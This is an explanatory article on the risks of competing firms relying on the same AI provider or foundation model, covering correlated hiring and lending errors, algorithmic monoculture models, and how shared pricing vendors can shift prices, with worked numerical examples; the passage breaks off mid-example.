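# Risks when competing firms rely on the same AI provider or foundation model

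## What does it mean for rival firms to share an AI provider?

A shared AI provider is a company whose software or model makes or recommends decisions for several competing firms. Two landlords on the same street may set their rents with the same program, or most lenders in a town may use one vendor's model to predict whether a borrower will repay. Rivals have always shared suppliers, such as accountants, wholesalers and power companies, but a shared AI provider supplies judgements about prices or people that the firms would otherwise each make for themselves. The tenants, job applicants and borrowers affected by these judgements did not choose the provider and often do not know its name.

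### The layers that rivals can share

Rivals share the most when they buy the same product and it gives them a finished score, shortlist or recommended price. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports that HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, had 700 client companies in 2021, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100. But firms that buy the same product may not use the same model. The hiring vendor pymetrics, which tests applicants with short computer games, ran 42 models across its client firms and trained them on each firm's current employees in the role being filled, as its researchers explain in Smith's interview *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026).

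An AI product may be built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that many different products use. Two banks that buy from different vendors can still depend on the same model, and may not know it, if both vendors send their queries to the same developer's model. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulators, embedded or "hidden" models were among the three AI risks that firms expected to grow most over the next three years, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

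Firms can also share data. A vendor may pool its clients' records and use them to train or run the product, so that each client's software draws on information about its rivals. This practice is at the centre of the dispute over the American company RealPage's rent software. Shared training data matters even when no firm learns a rival's secrets. Bommasani and colleagues found in experiments that models trained on the same data reliably became more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, which surprised the researchers, and much depended on how each user adapted the model. Training only a small final layer on top of an unchanged model (linear probing) led to more uniform outcomes than adjusting the model's own parameters (finetuning). A firm that only writes instructions for a commercial chatbot also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so its outcomes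 may be more uniform too, though the experiments don't establish this.

The lowest layer is the cloud, the rented computers on which everything else runs. Two lenders on the same cloud can use different models and disagree about every applicant, so the only risk they share is an outage that could stop them both.

Researchers call the general condition algorithmic monoculture. In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan defined it as many decision-makers relying on exactly the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues widened the definition to include algorithms built in similar ways. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and one of Bommasani's co-authors, told Smith that this weaker form is more typical.

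### Advice and automatic decisions

A pricing program can set a price itself or recommend one to a manager. In the 2024 survey, 55% of AI uses at UK financial firms involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The regulators' next edition, in October 2026, asked about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within fixed rules, 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes within a year. The two sets of figures do not form a trend, because the 2024 figures are percentages of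 uses and the 2026 figures are percentages of firms.

People therefore still have formal authority over nearly all final decisions, but they may not use it. In the same survey, only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, against 77% for systems they develop themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts instead (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A manager who does not understand a recommendation has little basis for rejecting it, and advice that everybody accepts has the same effect as an automatic decision. Overrides also make rivals' decisions differ only if their managers override in different cases. If every landlord refuses the program's rent cuts and accepts its increases, human review makes their pricing more alike.

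### Three channels of harm

**Coordination** means that rivals compete less hard than they would have on their own. If two hotels facing the same railway station each set their own prices, each gains by undercutting the other. A provider that prices rooms for both may have enough information to see that a price cut at one hotel mostly takes guests from the other, and its recommendations can keep both prices up even if the two managers have never spoken. Guests then pay more without any fault in the software, which may be doing exactly what both hotels bought it for.

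**Correlated errors** are mistakes that two systems make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. If someone applies to six shops that all use the same vendor's test, an odd result on that test counts against them six times. Sarah Bana studied the pymetrics records with Bommasani and Creel, and they found more applicants rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. In Smith's interview, she advises job seekers to apply widely because more applications through an identical process bring no new evaluation.

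**Common failure** occurs when many firms stop working, or start behaving badly, at the same time. For example, a customer who keeps accounts at two banks in case one has trouble may find that neither card works, because both banks run on the same cloud. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, warned that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system", Wraight reports. An outage is the most visible form, but a provider can also change its model overnight, and so change how every client behaves.

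For finance, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues distinguish the concentration of providers from the uniformity of models in a policy note based on a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. When there are few providers, each becomes heavily connected to the rest of the system, and its clients may find it costly to leave if it gets into trouble. When models are uniform, institutions take on similar exposures and react to a shock in similar ways, as they already do when they rely on a limited set of credit-scoring models. Either condition can occur without the other, since lenders on one cloud may run very different models and lenders with different vendors may use the same underlying model. Both add to systemic risk, the risk that many firms fail or act harmfully at the same time, so that the whole market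 suffers. The note treats overreliance as a separate problem, in which users who trust a model too much follow it blindly and may then abandon it all at once when it errs.

The risks depend on which layer the rivals share. A shared cloud exposes them to failing at the same time and to little else. Pooled data can help align their prices or their errors, even if each firm runs its own computers. A shared finished decision product can create all three risks.

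### Why correlation matters when accuracy stays the same

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants, and a good applicant applies to all ten. The applicant should expect 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 wrong refusals whether the lenders use ten unrelated models or one, because correlation between the lenders' errors doesn't change the average. It does change the chance that all ten refuse. That chance is about 1 in 10 trillion (0.05^10) if the errors are independent, and 5% if the lenders share one model that gives them all the same decision.

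| How the ten lenders decide | Expected wrong refusals | Chance that all ten wrongly refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent judgements | 0.5 | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| One common judgement for 30% of applicants, independent judgements for the rest | 0.5 | about 1.5% |
| One common judgement for every applicant | 0.5 | 5% |

If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a good applicant is 0.05¹⁰. If they share a single model, they all make the same decision, so the chance is 5%. In the middle row, all ten lenders act on one common draw 30% of the time, so the chance is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.05¹⁰, or about 1.5%, because the second term is negligible. Out of a million good applicants, about 50,000 would be refused by all ten lenders if they shared one model, while almost certainly none would be if the lenders' errors were independent.

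Sharing a model does reduce the number of people who are wrongly refused. With independent lenders, about 40% of good applicants meet at least one wrong refusal, compared with only 5% when the lenders share one model. The two arrangements would be equally bad if harm grew in proportion to the number of refusals, but the shared model is worse because most people need only one loan. An applicant who gets nine refusals and an acceptance loses some time and is annoyed, while one who gets ten refusals can't buy the house or car. The case against correlated errors depends on this difference, so it is weaker wherever a single wrong decision causes most of the harm.

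This literature calls it systemic rejection when every firm turns down the same person. Bommasani and colleagues measure it by dividing the observed rate at which all decision-makers fail the same person by the rate expected if their failures were independent. This adjusts for accuracy, since inaccurate systems will often all fail the same person by chance. If two lenders each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants, the expected rate is 0.25%. If both in fact reject the same 1%, the ratio is 4, while a ratio of 1 would mean no more overlap than chance. The ratio is less informative when there are many firms. For ten lenders sharing one model with a 5% error rate, it is 512 billion, which conveys much less than saying that all ten wrongly reject the same 5% of good applicants.

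Firms' decisions would not be completely independent without AI either. Lenders look at the same incomes, and some applicants deserve refusal everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues point out that human hiring managers also agree when they want the same skills or have the same prejudices. But human prejudice varies between firms. The researchers cite a field study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so a person whom one firm treats unfairly may still be treated fairly by the next. A shared provider adds only the overlap in decisions beyond what humans already produce, which is much smaller than the gap between 5% and one in ten trillion.

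### How concentrated is provision?

Automated decisions are already common in some markets. Smith cites a World Economic Forum estimate that more than 90% of employers use automated systems, including very simple filters, to filter or rank job applications. DIGIT reports that 86% of the firms that answered the British regulators' 2026 survey used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution that the mix of firms changed between editions.

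Third parties supplied 17% of reported uses of that AI in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Among the systems that firms rate as having the highest impact, the third-party share rose from 35% to 53% in two years, according to Wraight. This high-impact group grew in number but shrank from 16% of all systems to about 7%, so high-impact third-party systems are only about 4% of everything that firms reported. Reliance on third parties also varies within firms. In 2024, third parties supplied 65% of AI uses in human resources and 64% in risk and compliance, according to the Bank of England, so reliance was heaviest in a department that makes decisions about people.

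Cloud provision is the most concentrated layer. The three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that British firms reported in 2026. Worldwide, the top three serve more than 80% of financial firms, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*.

The use of models is less concentrated and changes faster. In Britain, the top three providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% two years earlier. The Cambridge survey found that 63% of financial firms had internal workflows built on external foundation models. OpenAI was in use at 76% of firms, Google at 57%, Anthropic at 35% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek at 15%. These figures add up to 183%, which means that the average firm used nearly two of the four providers, so they are not market shares. The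 leading provider's share can also fall quickly. According to data from Evident, which tracks AI at 50 large banks, OpenAI's technology was behind roughly half of the banks' announced uses with a named vendor in 2024, and a third by the end of 2025 (Sandle, 2026).

Evident's count leaves out every use that a bank kept quiet or announced without naming the vendor, and the evidence is usually incomplete in this way. Nobody has published the share of loan refusals, rents or job rejections that trace back to each foundation model. Most hiring vendors don't give researchers access to their records. Even supervisors are still working out which firms rely on which providers. At a June 2026 meeting of the Bank of England's AI consortium, one workshop reported that concentration arises particularly at the model and computing levels, and called for a shared understanding of firms' relationships with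 their AI providers, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

Better data on market shares would still not show how often clients' decisions coincide, which is the main unknown. A large share can overstate this overlap. For example, operations and IT account for about 31% of the AI systems in British finance, and two banks do not align their lending just because their programmers use the same coding assistant. The overlap can also be greater than a small share suggests if nominally separate vendors train on the same data.

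The same vendor share can produce very different rates of shared error. In the ten-lender example, suppose one vendor's model handles 30% of all loan applications and every other judgement is independent. If three lenders use the model for everything and seven never use it, all ten wrongly refuse about one good applicant in 26 billion. If all ten use it for 30% of their applicants, each choosing those applicants at random, the rate is about one in 1.1 million. If all ten use it for the same 30%, perhaps people with thin credit files, the rate is the 1.5% shown in the table. A regulator could tell which case describes the market only from records that follow the same applicants from lender to lender.

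## Why do rivals choose the same provider when the group may lose?

### Accuracy, data, cost and blame

Most firms that buy from a large AI provider do so because its product is better than anything they could build. In *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, Harrington and Ortner (2025) note that a specialist vendor of pricing software has more data and experience than any one client, and a stronger incentive to invest because it can license the result many times. Much the same applies to hiring and lending. A lender with a few hundred defaults can learn little about unusual borrowers, while a vendor that serves forty such lenders has thousands of cases. Bommasani and colleagues note that sharing also saves money by spreading the effort of building a system over many users.

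A popular choice is also easier for managers to defend. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, the economists Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations may rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. They assume that able managers all see parts of the same truth while poor ones see unrelated noise, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in her lecture slides *Reputational Herding*. Agreeing with others then looks like a sign of ability, and a manager who fails alongside others loses less standing than one who fails alone. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* tests the idea on stock analysts and finds that people with a high reputation are less likely to herd. A head of recruitment who buys the market leader's hiring test has an obvious excuse if it goes wrong, but applying this research to AI vendors is a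 guess because it covers only investments and forecasts.

Rivals may choose the same provider for its better predictions and lower costs, gains the group can share. The choice may also make it easier for managers to deflect blame, which helps them but doesn't improve their decisions.

### A better algorithm that leaves both employers worse off

Rivals can lose by sharing a product even when it is more accurate and nothing unexpected happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement, independently of its rival, or use a vendor's more accurate ranking, which is identical for every client. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

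Suppose three candidates apply, and their true ranking is A, B, C. A is worth 1 to an employer, and the others are worth 0. Under the standard Mallows model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to q^d, where d is the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order. A lower q means a more accurate ranking. In this example, q is 0.5 for the algorithm and 0.54 for each firm's own judgement.

For the algorithm, the correct ranking, ABC, has a weight of 1. The two rankings with one wrong pair have weights of 0.5 each, the two with two wrong pairs have 0.25 each, and the complete reversal has 0.125, for a total of 2.625. A, the best candidate, comes first in ABC and ACB, which have a combined weight of 1.5, so the algorithm ranks A first with probability 1.5 / 2.625, or 57.1%. It ranks A second 28.6% of the time and last 14.3% of the time. The same calculation for a firm's own judgement gives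 a 54.6% chance of ranking A first.

The table shows the expected value of one firm's hire, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 0.433 | 0.425 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.451 | 0.429 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and each expects 0.429, compared with 0.433 if the vendor had never existed. The chance that one of them hires the best candidate falls from 86.7% to 85.7%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which every driver has a reason to use a new road, but their using it makes everyone's journey longer.

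The loss comes from the firm that hires second. When both firms use their own judgement and the first misses A, the second assesses the two remaining candidates independently and picks A about 71% of the time. When they share a ranking and the first misses A, the second takes the next name on the list, which is A only 67% of the time. Overall, the first firm's chance of hiring A rises by 2.5 percentage points because the algorithm is more accurate, but the second firm's chance falls by 3.5 points.

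The pair would do best if only one firm adopted the algorithm, which would raise the chance of hiring A to 87.6%. But the firm without the algorithm would then expect 0.425, and could raise that to 0.429 by adopting it too. Neither firm is likely to notice the problem, because a manager who compares the algorithm with the old method will correctly find that the algorithm does better.

### How narrow is the result?

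The paradox arises only when the accuracy gain falls within a narrow range. In the example, each firm's own judgement puts the best candidate first 54.6% of the time. Both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if it does so between about 56.6% and 58.7% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival has adopted the algorithm does better by keeping its own judgement, so they don't both adopt. Above it, both adopt and hire the best candidate more often than before.

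Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under the Mallows rule two firms always face such a range, however accurate their own judgement is and however the candidates differ in quality. Their proof starts at the lower edge of the range, where a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or its own judgement. A firm using its own judgement does better if its rival doesn't use the algorithm either, because a less accurate rival leaves the best candidate behind more often. Both firms would therefore do better if neither adopted the algorithm. If the algorithm is then made very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, but both are still worse off than if neither had.

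Cost can make the problem more common, since firms may accept a cheap shared ranking even when it is no more accurate than their own. If q is 0.54 for everyone, sharing cuts the chance of hiring the best candidate to 84.1%, though the savings may make up for this.

Other assumptions about errors give different answers. With normally distributed errors and three candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan report a case in which the employers lose about 4% of the total value. With three firms and four candidates under the Mallows rule, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also found a case with 15 candidates in which the second firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. Under another common rule, Plackett-Luce, sharing makes no difference, because the rule in effect draws each place on the list afresh, so the second name is as good as an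 independent opinion. If some hires cost more than they produce, the losses can be severe enough to leave the firms with a negative total where a positive one was possible.

The 2021 paper left open how much could be lost with many firms and many vendors. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that if firms choose their own sources of advice, they end up with at least half of the best achievable total. To see why, consider the people the firms would hire if each used the source it has in the best arrangement. If at least half of the value lies in people whom earlier firms hire anyway when firms choose for themselves, the actual total is already at least half of the best. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available to firms that switch to those sources, and since no firm wants to switch, they must already be getting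 at least that much.

This rules out a collapse but still allows a large loss. It also assumes that no candidate has negative value, and that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources violate the second condition badly enough, the loss has no upper limit. A model biased against some group of applicants could violate that condition for those applicants.

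The loss can be larger if firms have no choice. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, found that when many firms judge applicants independently, as a group they come close to hiring only the best. Firms that share one evaluation can't do this. Their model compares the two arrangements but doesn't cover which one firms would choose. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, call the 2021 gap modest and dependent on particular conditions, which seems right. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

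### Firms that respond strategically

The firms in the 2021 model choose a ranking and then follow it exactly. A real employer can see the same scores as its rivals and still pursue different applicants. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) studies firms that all see the same score for each applicant, the probability that the applicant would pass an interview. Each firm can interview only a limited share of the pool. It makes an offer to everyone who passes, and an applicant with several offers picks one at random.

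In one example from Baek and colleagues, two firms can each interview 20% of the applicants, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose an applicant who would pass at one firm would also pass at the other. If both firms naively interview the top 20%, they compete for the same people and together hire 18% of the pool. If they split the top 40% between them, they hire 32%, and neither gains by changing its list. A firm may even interview the top tenth and the third tenth but skip the second, because its rival is interviewing that group. When each firm can interview very few people, acting strategically multiplies total hires by nearly the number of firms. In every case Baek and colleagues computed, a central planner could have done less than 15% better than the strategic firms.

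So even if every firm relies entirely on one algorithm, they need not all pursue the same people. But each firm has to know whom its rivals are interviewing, and it can't learn this from its own records. If 10% of interviews lead to a hire in one group of applicants and 15% do in another, a firm would need 80 interviews in each group to identify the better one with 80% confidence, and 254 in each for 95%. Baek and colleagues conclude that the platform would have to tell firms how many rivals are interviewing each candidate. Their model doesn't include wages, so it can't show whether employers with this information would also offer less to candidates no other firm wants.

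Splitting the list also doesn't help an applicant whose score is lower than it should be. In the two-firm example, neither firm interviews anyone with a score below 0.6. The scores are correct by assumption, so the model doesn't include this harm.

In some markets, firms have a strategic reason to become more alike. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two sellers who each predict whether a customer will pay full price or needs a discount. A seller who asks full price risks losing the sale to a rival who offers the discount. If both use the same model, they make the same prediction and neither undercuts the other. When customers are very sensitive to price, the sellers can earn more from a shared model that is right 60% of the time than from independent models that are right 72% of the time. Customers are always worse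 off when the predictions are more correlated.

Firms have a reason to choose different providers when buyers reward novelty. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) had language models play Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if no other player gives it. Switching models varied the answers far more than changing the prompt did, so players gained by using different models. The best model depended on the number of rivals, and weaker models kept some of the market. In his theory, stronger competition brings more variety, though still less than would be best for everyone.

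This helps only if different models are available and someone chooses between them. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) shows that developers with similar ways of turning investment into capability can end up with similar models, so firms may have fewer distinct models to choose from. Letting the models choose the action may not work well either. In experiments in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models were much better than people at coordinating on the same answer but much worse at deliberately giving different ones, even though they often correctly stated that the way to differ was to pick an obscure answer.

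### Adoption that feeds on itself

In the example with three candidates, when one employer adopts the algorithm, the other has less reason to adopt it. The algorithm is worth an extra 0.018 to a firm whose rival uses its own judgement, but only 0.004 to a firm whose rival has already adopted it. By contrast, many products become more valuable to each firm as more of its rivals use them.

A provider can become more attractive to a firm as more of its rivals use it. When the provider pools its clients' data, each new client's records may improve the predictions for everyone, though the improvement from each extra client probably shrinks. Wide adoption can also protect a firm from blame, because the excuse that everybody uses a product is more convincing when most firms do. In the model by Jo and colleagues, sellers gain from the shared predictor only if their rival also has it. In Harrington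 and Ortner's model of pricing software, the amount a firm will pay rises with the adoption rate, so either every firm that can adopt the software does so or none does.

Suppose a product costs 5 and is worth 3 to a firm that uses it alone, and its value rises steadily to 7 as all the firm's rivals adopt it. No firm will buy it if they all expect nobody else to, but they will all buy it if they expect their rivals to, since a firm that left would give up something worth 7 to save 5. Because the same product at the same price can have the whole market or none of it, a provider's large share is weak evidence that its product is much better than the alternatives. That share is also hard to undo, since a firm might prefer a market in which rivals used different products and still have no reason to leave first.

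People do not always follow this logic. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which 300 participants set prices in two-firm markets. Two-thirds of them could use the same pricing algorithm, which kept prices at the monopoly level when both firms followed it. The participants knew that it could raise their profits, and if both firms in a market adopted it, neither could gain by undercutting the other. Between 45% and 86% adopted it, depending on the round and on whether they could override its prices, but adoption fell as they gained experience. Some undercut the algorithm or overrode its advice, which made it less attractive to the others, and by the final round prices were lower than in markets where nobody had an algorithm. The algorithm did not learn from its users during the experiment, so it could not improve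 as more people adopted it, as a vendor's product might.

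## Can a shared pricing provider raise prices without any agreement?

Normann and colleagues built the shared algorithm in their experiment to aim at the monopoly price. A commercial vendor chooses its own design, and that choice depends on how the vendor earns its money. Since the 1980s, economists have studied arrangements in which one agent acts for several principals, which they call common agency. Here the principals are rival firms, and the agent is the vendor that sets or recommends their prices.

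### How rivals can sell out to one agent

Bernheim and Whinston (1985), in *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion*, analysed firms that hand part of their marketing to an outside agent, such as a broker. Each firm chooses its agent, sets its own price and sets the agent's commission without consulting its rivals. They found an equilibrium (a set of choices where no firm gains by changing only its own) in which prices and all other outcomes are the same as a cartel would have chosen.

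Suppose two hotels can each let an extra room at no cost, and each lets 10 − 2p + P rooms, where p is its own price and P is its rival's. If they compete, each charges 3.33 and earns 22.2. In a cartel, each would charge 5 and earn 25. The cartel is hard to sustain because each hotel can earn more by undercutting the other. If one charges 5, the other maximizes its profit by charging 3.75. It then earns 28.1, while its rival's profit falls to 18.8.

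Now suppose both hotels hire the same agent. The agent keeps all the room revenue and pays each hotel a fixed 25. If one hotel names a price of 3.75, the agent collects 28.1 from that hotel's rooms but only 18.8 from the other's, so its total falls from 50 to 46.9. It still owes the other hotel 25, which leaves 21.9 for the hotel that cut its price. That hotel loses 3.1 by cutting, although it would have gained 3.1 without the agent. Each hotel therefore prefers a price of 5, even though it bargains only with the agent and only for itself.

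Rey and Vergé (2008), in *Resale Price Maintenance and Interlocking Relationships*, describe the same logic for manufacturers that sell through one shop. When a manufacturer supplies the shop at cost in return for a fixed fee, its rival becomes the residual claimant on both brands, gaining or losing whatever their total profit gains or loses. They also show that fixed fees no longer keep prices at the monopoly level when two competing shops both stock the two brands. By analogy, two pricing vendors that compete for the same hotels should find it harder than a single vendor to produce cartel prices.

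A hotel could also leave the agent and sell its own rooms. It would earn 22.2 if the other hotel responded by cutting its price to 3.33, but 28.1 if the other hotel stayed at 5. So the arrangement is stable only if the remaining hotel would respond to a departure by competing on price.

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) generalises the argument to any number of principals and to an agent whose actions they can't observe. Each principal offers a payment that depends on results. In equilibrium, each one in effect passes an equal share of its profit to every other principal through the agent, until they all want the same thing. The paper proves that the principals always get the agent's chosen action at the lowest possible total cost. It also shows that independent principals do as well as a cartel would if the agent already prefers what they jointly want, doesn't care which action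 it takes, or is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average pay. Otherwise the principals generally do worse than if they cooperated. In a standard case, each principal bears the full cost of encouraging more effort but gets only part of the benefit, so the agent does too little.

The cooperative result in the 1986 paper is efficient only from the principals' point of view. If the principals are competing sellers, their customers may pay higher prices.

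### What the vendor's contract rewards

The conditions on the agent look easy for a software company to meet. Calculating a high price takes no more effort than calculating a low one, and a large vendor with many clients can ignore fluctuations in any one market. But the theory also applies only if each firm's payment varies with results, because rivals compensate each other through those payments.

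Under a flat licence fee, once the hotels have paid, the vendor earns the same whether rooms cost 3 or 5, and no money passes between the hotels through the vendor. The vendor does care about the size of the next fee, so it has a reason to design a product that firms will pay a lot for, which is not the same as maximising their joint profit.

A vendor paid a share of revenue earns more when the two hotels' combined revenue rises. In the example, it would want both to charge 5, the cartel price, because rooms cost nothing to let and revenue therefore equals profit. If each room cost 2 to let, competing hotels would charge 4.67 and a cartel 6, but the vendor would still want 5, which brings in the most revenue. If each room cost 4, competing hotels would charge 6, more than the vendor would want. Revenue sharing is therefore most worrying where an extra sale costs little, as with hotel rooms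 and empty flats. The vendor also has to keep its clients, any of whom might leave and undercut the rest.

Developers of language models usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. If two hotels ask the same chatbot for prices, the developer earns more when they send more queries, whatever prices the chatbot recommends. Common agency therefore gives no reason to expect cartel prices here. If they appear, they must come from the model's behavior rather than the contract.

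Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, assumes that the vendor charges a flat fee. A vendor whose pay depended on competitors' profits could in effect manage a cartel, so competition law gives vendors a reason to avoid such contracts. Harrington uses the model, which has two firms in each market, to examine whether consumers can still be harmed when the vendor charges a flat fee.

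### A vendor that lives on licence fees

Harrington and Ortner extend this model to a market of many small firms. Each firm sells a − bp + dP, where P is now the average price of all its rivals. Here a is the strength of demand, which varies between parts of the market, such as neighbourhoods or types of room. Only the vendor can see a. The vendor sells a rule that turns each value of a into a price, and chooses the rule and the fee that bring in the most money.

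This example keeps b = 2, d = 1 and zero cost, with demand a equal to 12 in half of the submarkets and 8 in the other half. Every firm adopts the software and commits to its prices. The fair comparison is with the competitive benchmark, the prices that firms would set if each designed its own equally well-informed algorithm. In that benchmark, each firm's best price p is (a + P)/4. Since all firms choose the same price, P equals p, and the price is a/3.

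The vendor's rule sets price at an average plus γ × (a − 10), where a is demand and γ is how much price changes with it. With the average held at 3.33, adjusting prices to demand adds 4γ(1 − γ) to each firm's profit. Independent firms end up with γ = 1/3, which adds 0.89. The vendor picks γ = 1/2, which adds the maximum of 1.00, and takes that whole gain as its fee.

| Who designs the prices | Price when demand is 12 | Price when demand is 8 | Average price | Profit per firm, before any fee | Consumer surplus per firm |
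|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see demand | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 22.22 | 24.22 |
| Each firm, with its own algorithm | 4.00 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 23.11 | 23.11 |
| A shared vendor | 4.33 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 23.22 | 22.72 |
| A cartel | 6.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 26.00 | 13.00 |

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.

The shared vendor's prices are higher than the benchmark when demand is strong and lower when it is weak. The vendor sets every client's price at once, so it takes into account that each firm can charge more in a busy submarket if the others do too. A firm that designs its own algorithm takes the others' prices as given. The gap between the vendor's prices and the benchmark grows as more firms in the market use the vendor. When every firm uses it, the vendor's price in a busy submarket is 0.33 above the benchmark,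 compared with about 0.10 when half do.

### Why the vendor adds no markup

A vendor able to set every firm's prices would still leave the average at the competitive level, because a firm will pay only for what it gains over staying out. Raising the average would bring clients' profits closer to a cartel's and let them afford a higher fee, but it would help the firms that stay out even more, so firms would pay less to join.

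Suppose the vendor adds 0.50 to every price. Each client's profit before the fee rises from 23.22 to 24.64. A firm that doesn't buy the software can't see demand, so it must charge one price everywhere, but it can now undercut clients whose prices average 3.83. It charges 3.46, and its profit rises from 22.22 to 23.92. The most a firm will pay for the software is the difference between these two profits, which falls from 1.00 to 0.72. The vendor therefore earns less, even though its clients' profits have risen.

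At the full cartel prices of 6 and 4, a firm that used the software would earn 26.0 and a firm that stayed out would earn 28.1, so no firm would take the software even for free.

A high sensitivity to demand doesn't help outsiders in this way. They charge one price everywhere, so their profit depends only on the average of the other firms' prices, not on how much those prices vary. This is why the vendor's pricing differs from the benchmark in its sensitivity to demand but not in its average.

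The argument relies on outsiders being badly informed. In the example, an outsider who could see demand would earn 23.35 against the vendor's prices, more than a client earns even before paying the fee, so it would have no reason to subscribe. If clients could build decent forecasts of their own, the vendor would have to keep its prices closer to the benchmark.

### Why clients follow the recommendations

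So far we have assumed that firms commit to the vendor's prices. In Harrington and Ortner's main model, firms can override those prices and have a reason to. A client that receives a recommendation of 4.33 can infer that demand is strong, but its most profitable price is 4.08, and when the recommendation is 2.33, its most profitable price is 2.58. Charging these prices instead of the recommended ones would raise its profit by 0.125 for as long as nobody reacted.

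The vendor refuses to serve any firm that overrides its recommended price. This deters a firm only if the fee leaves it some of the benefit of the service, so the vendor can't charge for the whole benefit. Suppose firms value next period's profit at 90% of this period's (a discount factor of 0.9). The vendor then recommends 4.30 and 2.37, slightly less extreme prices than before, and lowers its fee to 0.988. Each client keeps about 0.011 per period. A client that overrides gains 0.099 once and loses 0.011 in every later period. Those losses are worth 0.099 today, so the client is just willing to comply.

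If firms care only about the present, the vendor can do no better than recommend the benchmark prices of 4.00 and 2.67. As firms become more patient, the recommended prices approach 4.33 and 2.33. Frequent price changes have the same effect because the next period comes sooner. The firms need not agree on anything or even know who else subscribes, since each complies because of its own dealings with the vendor.

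The vendor's threat to drop a client is credible in this model because each client is so small that losing one barely reduces the vendor's income. A vendor with only two clients in a town would lose half its local income by dropping one. The model also predicts that clients accept every recommendation, but in practice they don't. Harrington and Ortner quote the US government's complaint against RealPage, which put the average acceptance rate between 2017 and mid-2023 at 40–50%, counting a recommendation as accepted if the final price was within 1% of it. More than 85% of final prices were within 5% of the recommendation. Harrington and Ortner acknowledge that there is still no theory of partial compliance.

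### Consumers can lose at the same average price

In Harrington's 2022 model, outsourced pricing harms consumers even though the average price doesn't change, at least when demand varies enough. In the table, buyers facing the shared vendor's prices take 7.67 units at 4.33 and 5.67 units at 2.33. They would buy the same total at a uniform price of 3.33, but because they buy more at the higher price, they pay an average of 3.48 per unit.

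Most of the loss in consumer surplus would occur without a shared vendor. Surplus falls by 1.11 when firms start adjusting prices to demand with their own algorithms, and by another 0.39 when one vendor designs the prices for all of them. The vendor's effect in this example is small, about 1.7% of the benchmark surplus, compared with 44% for a cartel. A regulator who looked only at average prices would miss the vendor's effect.

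The shared vendor's effect on price swings is larger when the products are closer substitutes. If d, which measures substitutability, rises from 1 to 1.5, independent algorithms would charge 4.80 when demand is high and 3.20 when it is low, while the shared vendor would charge 6.00 and 2.00. Fiercer competition normally protects consumers from swings in demand by tying prices more closely to costs, and the shared vendor removes much of this protection where it would have been greatest.

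### What pooled data adds

In the example, rivals in a submarket all face the same demand, but real hotels can be busy on different nights. A vendor that holds two hotels' bookings can raise the price at one because the other is filling up. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* (Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, 2026) compares markets where algorithms may use rivals' data with markets where they may not. Pooling this data makes each seller's price respond more to its own demand and to its rival's, and makes the two prices move together more. These effects are stronger when the sellers share a vendor.

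A two-hotel version of the example shows why. Each hotel's demand is either 12 or 8, independently of the other's, and the vendor maximises its fee as before.

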